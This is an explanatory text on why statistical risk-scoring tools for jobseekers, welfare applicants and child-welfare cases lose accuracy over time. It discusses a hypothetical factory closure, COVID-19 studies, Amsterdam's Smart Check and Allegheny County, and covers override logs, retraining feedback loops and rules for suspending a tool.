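### A factory closure

Suppose a town loses the factory that employs most of its welders. The risk of long-term unemployment rises from 10 to 30 percent for experienced welders and stays the same for everyone else. The table compares this with a recession that doubles everyone's odds of long-term unemployment. In both cases, the model's scores still reflect the old risks.

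| Group of 100 jobseekers | Model's score | True risk after the closure | True risk in the recession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recent work | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| Shop assistants | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Experienced welders | 10% | 30% | 18% |

If the employment office has 200 places for intensive help and fills them from the highest score down, it helps the people with no recent work and the shop assistants. After the closure, this reaches 60 people who would otherwise stay unemployed for a long time, while choosing the welders instead of the shop assistants would reach 70. Changing the threshold can't produce that choice, because any threshold low enough to include the welders also includes the shop assistants. The office needs a model that treats the welders differently, or a separate rule for people from the closed factory.

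The recession leaves the ranking intact, so the office can fill its 200 places as before. But if it helps everyone with a risk above 30 percent, it will miss the shop assistants, who still score 20. Recalibration solves this by adding 0.69 to b₀ in the logistic regression formula, which doubles everyone's odds and leaves the other weights unchanged. Lowering the threshold on the old scores from 30 to about 18 percent selects the same people.

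### Overrides as an early warning

If long-term unemployment means more than six months without work, the office can't learn until July which of the welders who register in January become long-term unemployed. Their counsellors, however, hear about the closure at the first meeting.

Suppose counsellors normally override the recommendation to "search alone" for one welder in 20. This month 20 welders register, and counsellors override it for five of them. If nothing had changed, the chance of five or more overrides would be about 0.3 percent. But an agency that checks 200 occupations of this size every month should expect a cluster like this by chance about once every two months, so it can use the count only to decide where to look. If all five counsellors recorded the closure of the same factory as their reason, the agency can confirm it by phone and then offer help to the other 15 welders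 too.

A sudden rise in the number of welders registering would also reveal the layoffs, but it wouldn't show whether other firms were hiring the welders. Counsellors may know that, but they may also be repeating a rumour, so the agency should check before it changes any scores. The method also needs staff who are willing to override. In Poland, clerks almost never changed a profile, so the agency would have learned very little from a log of overrides.

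### Jobseeker profiling during COVID-19

The pandemic raised the risk of long-term unemployment generally and also changed how people ranked by that risk. Kunaschk and Lang (2022), in *Can Algorithms Reliably Predict Long-Term Unemployment in Times of Crisis?*, simulated how models would have performed in Germany, where no such tool was in use. They fitted each year's models to data on people who had become unemployed two years earlier. The last row of the table follows from the first row.

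| | Registered in 2018 | Registered January to September 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployed for more than six months | 28.7% | 40.5% |
| AUC of the random forest | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| AUC of logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Forest's accuracy at its best threshold | 72.3% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy of predicting that nobody stays unemployed | 71.3% | 59.5% |

Accuracy fell by almost 10 points, mostly because the task became harder. Predicting that everyone will find work is accurate only when nearly everyone does. The forest's lead over that prediction grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points. The AUC is more informative here because it measures only how well the model ranks people, and it fell modestly. Even in 2020, the forest ranked people better than logistic regression had in any of the normal years.

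In Kunaschk and Lang's study, the models' AUC fell by 5 to 6 points between early 2018 and early 2020, whether people had worked all, some or none of the previous year. They had expected the models to do worst for people with good work histories, who had rarely faced long-term unemployment before. The fall varied more by sector, at almost 11 points for people from manufacturing, 10 for construction and 2 for health. Its size didn't track the rise in long-term unemployment, which was only moderate in construction. An agency that checked its model only in the sectors with the largest rises could therefore have missed one of the largest falls in AUC.

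More recent training data would not have prevented the problem. Kunaschk and Lang also fitted monthly models to data from one year earlier, and the AUC of these models fell by more than 3 points at worst. The share of people facing long unemployment began rising among those who registered in September 2019, because the six months after their registration ran into the first lockdown. Nobody could have known this when they registered, but by April 2020 any caseworker knew that restaurants had closed.

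In a 2014 questionnaire cited by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, most American states reported using statistics to identify unemployment claimants likely to use up their benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Serving Unemployment Insurance Claimants During a Public Health Crisis* (2022) describes what happened during the pandemic to a programme that calls such claimants in for compulsory meetings. New weekly claims rose almost 25-fold in three weeks. Yet only 5 of the 32 states that answered the question in late 2020 had recently changed how they targeted the programme, and only 4 of 47 had in spring 2021. About three quarters suspended the programme for a time, because offices closed and staff had to process claims. The survey recorded what states did, so it can't show whether keeping the old targeting was a mistake.

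### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Even if society hasn't changed, a model can also fail in live use when its training cases differ from the cases it is used on. Amsterdam built Smart Check to select the social assistance applications that needed investigation, a task caseworkers had previously done. The model used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

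Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of those training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of benefit recipients. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If half of the training cases and 7 percent of live applications really needed investigation, and nothing else differed, an application that scored 0.56 would have only about a 9 percent chance of needing investigation. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56 percent chance. This part of the problem resembles the recession, and a higher threshold would have fixed it.

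The biases were harder to fix. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, and found a different pattern at each stage.

| Who or what selected applications | Groups with more wrongful flags |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model, tested on applications from 2021 and 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals, men |
| Reweighted model, in development | Little difference by nationality; still men |
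| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals, women |

To correct the first model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the opposite among cases that had not deserved it. Internal tests then showed fairer results and a 20 percent improvement in accuracy. Lighthouse Reports found that in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

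By contrast, the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced their screening entirely, leaving the city without a comparison from the same months. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody can separate the model's effect from changes in who applied.

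The evidence of bias may be inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 80 women and 66 men, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time. The reversal could therefore be partly noise, though the real counts may have been higher and the evidence stronger.

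Even so, the pilot gave the city good reason to distrust its development results. In the tool's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city had claimed that the model could judge better than a staff member which applications deserved investigation. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use but still contains the claim.

### Keeping a person's score current

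Frequent data updates let the score reflect a new job or a father's departure sooner. They require live connections between databases, which cost money to maintain and can fail unnoticed. The fault that produced false zeros in Allegheny County lasted two and a half years. A daily comparison with the training data might have caught it earlier. For example, if 30 percent of families in the training data had no earlier reports and 60 percent of this week's families seem to have none, staff should check the queries before using the scores. Updates also can't supply facts that never reach the database, like the jobs that Swedish staff found in case notes but not in the registers.

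An expiry date stops caseworkers from relying on an old score. If 2 percent of families have an important change each month, about 22 percent of year-old scores will predate at least one such change, compared with 6 percent of three-month-old scores. But producing new scores takes work, and the software may rerun the model on the same old records and put today's date on the result. Evidence for strict limits is also weak. The German caseworkers' older forecasts were no less accurate than their recent ones, though model scores may age differently. It may be better for a score to expire after an event such as a change of custody than after a fixed number of days.

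Clients are often the first to know that a record is wrong. Letting them correct it takes staff time, because someone has to show them the inputs, check their evidence and rerun the score. In Sweden, updating a profile sometimes changed the recommendation. But people have little reason to report errors that work in their favour, and those with an adviser or good Dutch or Swedish will correct more errors than others. An invitation to correct the record can also turn into a duty to disprove a debt, as it did under Robodebt. Nor does correcting records fix drift, as with the welders, whose risk the model underestimates even though their records are accurate.

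### Reasons and random reviews

An override log is more useful if caseworkers choose a reason from a short list and add a sentence of detail. The agency can then send "wrong record" cases to the data team. It may need to make updates more frequent if caseworkers choose "recent event", or change its rule to take existing services into account if they choose "already getting help". Many of the Swedish caseworkers' reasons, for example, were eligibility rules that the service could have built into its tool.

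The list takes time to fill in, and busy staff may choose the quickest option, such as "other", which was very common in the Danish job centre's records. A list can also discourage caseworkers from acting on an impression that fits none of the options, so it should include "hard to put into words".

The log doesn't show when caseworkers followed a wrong recommendation. To find those errors, an agency has to review a random sample of decisions that followed the recommendation as well as a sample of overrides. Suppose caseworkers followed 900 recommendations in a month and overrode 100. Reviewers examine 50 of each and judge 5 of the followed recommendations and 20 of the overrides to be wrong. Over the whole month, that implies about 90 wrong decisions among those that followed the tool and 40 among the overrides. The error rate is four times as high for overrides, but tightening the rules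 on them would leave most of the errors in place.

At an hour per case, this review takes 100 hours, and its results are still rough. Five errors in 50 cases could mean about 30 to 200 errors among the 900. Reviewers tend to justify decisions they already know about, so they should judge each case before they see the recommendation or the outcome. Reviewers who have only the file may mark a caseworker wrong for acting on something a client told her.

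Before its pilot, Amsterdam had investigators recheck applications that its first model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants, and this exposed the model's bias. Finding the applications that a model misses requires checking a random sample of the unflagged ones. Caseworkers in the pilot could refer unflagged applications for investigation, but that would find only the ones that aroused suspicion.

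### Retraining on the tool's own effects

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift. In 2023, Alabama updated the model it uses to select unemployment claimants, according to the Alabama Department of Workforce. GAO reports that the US Labor Department now asks states when they last updated their models and what schedule they follow. The answers can help identify a neglected model, but a recent update doesn't show that the new version is better. The agency should run both versions on the same recent cases before it switches. Staff also have to relearn what the scores mean, since a family that scored 16 on the old version may score 12 on the new one.

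A harder problem is that a tool in use affects the outcomes developers will use to retrain it. Suppose a group of jobseekers has a 40 percent risk of long-term unemployment, and their high score gets them help that halves the risk. Developers retrain the model on these results, and it now scores the group at 20 percent. The agency then withdraws the help, and the risk returns to 40 percent. Both versions of the model were accurate for the period their data came from.

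In child protection, the effect can be the opposite. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families each face the same 10 percent risk of serious neglect, and an investigation detects it 80 percent of the time. The agency investigates 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, so it records 64 cases in the first and 16 in the second. A model that counted every report closed without investigation as safe would rate the first group's risk four times as high, giving the agency a reason to keep investigating it more. Training only on investigated reports, as Allegheny's developers did, gives an estimated risk of 8 percent for both groups if the agency chose families at random within each group. If screeners investigated the second group only after the most alarming calls, selective labels would still distort the comparison.

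Retraining the Allegheny tool involved a trade-off between feedback, where the tool influences the data it learns from, and drift, where older data stop reflecting current conditions. The second version used reports up to July 2014 and removals in the two years after each report. All of those outcomes came before the first version launched in August 2016, so the tool could not have influenced them. But when the second version replaced the first at the end of 2018, its newest training report was more than four years old. Later data would have been more current, though the tool would have influenced them. *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, summarises research showing that the tool made investigations more likely for high-risk reports and less likely for low-risk ones.

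Other changes to the tool, such as dropping the second target and widening the low-risk rule, depended on what the county wanted the score to do, not on new circumstances. Retraining would not have made either change.

An agency can limit feedback by recording what help each person received and by randomising some decisions near the threshold, where it is least sure what to do. Randomising does harm if some people miss out on help they needed, and it may be unacceptable where a child could be in danger.

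Retraining a model on caseworkers' overrides can build their prejudices into its recommendations. Developers might do this to update the model without waiting for outcomes, treating each override as the right answer. Suppose the model recommends closing reports on 100 minority families and 100 other families, all in equal danger, and caseworkers override it to investigate 20 of the minority families and 10 of the others. A model trained to reproduce those choices would raise the scores of minority families, even without data on ethnicity, if it had postcodes or other data that differed between the groups. Caseworkers who then followed its recommendations would repeat their colleagues' prejudice, and the log would no longer contain any overrides to question.

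A model trained on past investigations can have different biases from the caseworkers. Amsterdam admitted that its labels from past investigations were open to subjective interpretation, yet its first model was biased against non-Dutch nationals and men, while caseworkers' wrongful flags fell more on Dutch nationals and women. An agency therefore can't infer a model's bias from its staff's and has to measure both. It is safer to check what overrides report before changing the model. For example, five overrides that mention a factory closure justify calling the factory, and the agency can add the closure to the model once it is confirmed.

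### When to suspend a tool

A suspension rule sets out in advance what would make the agency switch a tool off, who decides, and what staff will do instead. Without one, a project's failures will be judged by people who have worked on it for years. Amsterdam's project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing after the pilot, although he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

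According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model failed the condition that the city had to be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No test on 1,600 applications could provide that certainty, and the caseworkers would not have met the condition either. The city went back to the caseworkers' screening, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. A better rule would compare the tool with whatever would replace it and state how large a difference matters.

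There were other grounds for stopping. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the model in March 2022, before the pilot, partly because they thought it disproportionate to run everyone's data through a model when only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Better accuracy would not have answered that objection, so a rule based only on performance would not have covered it.

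Rules that depend on outcomes can also take effect too late. The outcomes of Germans who registered in March 2020 were not known until September, months after the first lockdown had eased. An agency needs earlier triggers, such as a jump in new claims, a cluster of overrides with the same reason, or a sudden change in the share of missing data. These will cause some false alarms, which do less harm if the agency can suspend part of a tool. After the factory closure, the office could stop showing recommendations for welders and let counsellors decide those cases, while keeping the tool for everyone else.
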